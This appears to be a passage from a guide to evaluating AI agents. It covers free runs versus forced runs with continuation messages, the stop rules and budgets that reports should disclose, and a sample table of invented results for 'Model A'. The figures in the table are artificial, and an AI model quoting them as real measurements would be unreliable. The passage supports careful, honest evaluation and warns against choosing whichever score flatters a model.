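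A failure in a forced run doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability. "The model did not succeed under these prompts, tools and budgets" is more accurate than "the model cannot do this".

An evaluator making claims about a product should use that product's stop rule. That means free runs if the product lets the model stop, or prompted runs with the same messages if the product sends continuation messages. Cost also matters. On the 21 tasks, Kang and colleagues' free DeepSeek runs cost an average of $0.21 each, compared with $3.36 for the runs with continuation messages and summaries. The more expensive runs yielded more capabilities, but a customer might not consider them worth the extra money.

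Claims about a model's willingness to act also need free runs, with text replies counted as outcomes. If a model agrees to delete a file only after a continuation message, the report should mention that message, because readers of "the model deleted the file" would assume that it acted without encouragement. Zhang and colleagues found in experiments with broken search tools that success alone doesn't show why a model stopped.

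### What to report

A reader needs the following information to interpret a free or forced score:

- The tool-choice setting for each request, including any changes during the run.
- The exact continuation message, whether it comes as a user or system message, and what triggers it.
- The number of messages sent per run, with the range as well as the total.
- Success before the first message, and the number of runs repaired or broken afterwards.
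- The stop rule, including whether there is a submit tool and what happens after a reply without a tool call.
- The budget in tool calls, tokens and time, and whether the model knew it.
- The number of runs with each kind of ending.
- Any condition that is missing, marked as missing, with the reason.

The sample table below uses the invented results for Model A. Each condition has one run on each of the 100 tasks.

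| | Free | Prompted | Required-call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-choice setting | `auto` | `auto` | Missing: the model rejects the setting |
| Continuation message | None | "Your last response contained no tool call. You may continue, or call `submit()` to finish." | Missing |
| Messages sent | 0 | 71 in total, 0 to 9 per run | Missing |
| Solved before the first message | 52 | 51 | Missing |
| Repaired / broken afterwards | Not applicable | 11 / 1 | Missing |
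| Solved at the end | 52 | 61 | Missing |
| Stop rule | Submission or first reply without a call | Submission or limit | Missing |
| Budget | 200 calls, not stated to the model | 200 calls, not stated to the model | Missing |
| Finished | 52 | 61 | Missing |
| Premature stop | 31 | 18 | Missing |
| Justified stop | 3 | 4 | Missing |
| Question | 5 | 0 | Missing |
| Refusal | 2 | 1 | Missing |
| Limit reached | 7 | 16 | Missing |

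An evaluator should mark the last column as missing, because a blank could mean zero, not tested or not applicable. They shouldn't fill the gap with the prompted score, since the two methods of forcing can produce different results. The gap is unavoidable for models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which reject required calls.

A question doesn't end a prompted run, so the zero for questions doesn't mean that the model never asked one. If questions matter, the report should count them separately. *Diagnosing with Insights* uses the label "termination miss" for an agent that keeps acting after giving its final answer. In a prompted run, the harness may have caused this by sending a message after that answer, so coders should check for such a message before attributing the error to the model.

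Recent work on reporting supports this level of detail, but common practice doesn't yet provide it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, concludes that readers can interpret a benchmark score only alongside the configuration that produced it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a disclosure standard, and its definition of the harness includes the rules for retrying and stopping. Inspect Evals is a public collection of evaluations that run in Inspect. The report template in its instructions, *AGENTS.md*, has columns for the model, provider, accuracy, standard error and time, but none for the stop rule or continuation message. Evaluators could add these in the notes.

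Inspect Evals also provides automatic checks that search agents' transcripts for refusals, formatting failures and outside faults such as network problems. Evaluators can write their own checks, and one for premature stops would be useful. METR asks researchers to read every run in the final test that scored below the maximum and describe why the agent failed.

Evaluators should also choose the main condition before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer could publish the forced score when it wants the model to look capable and the free score when it wants the model to look safe. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) offers a protocol for registering an evaluation's plan in advance and reporting its results. A plan for comparing free and forced runs should fix the continuation message, the budget, the number of runs per task and the rule for labelling each ending.
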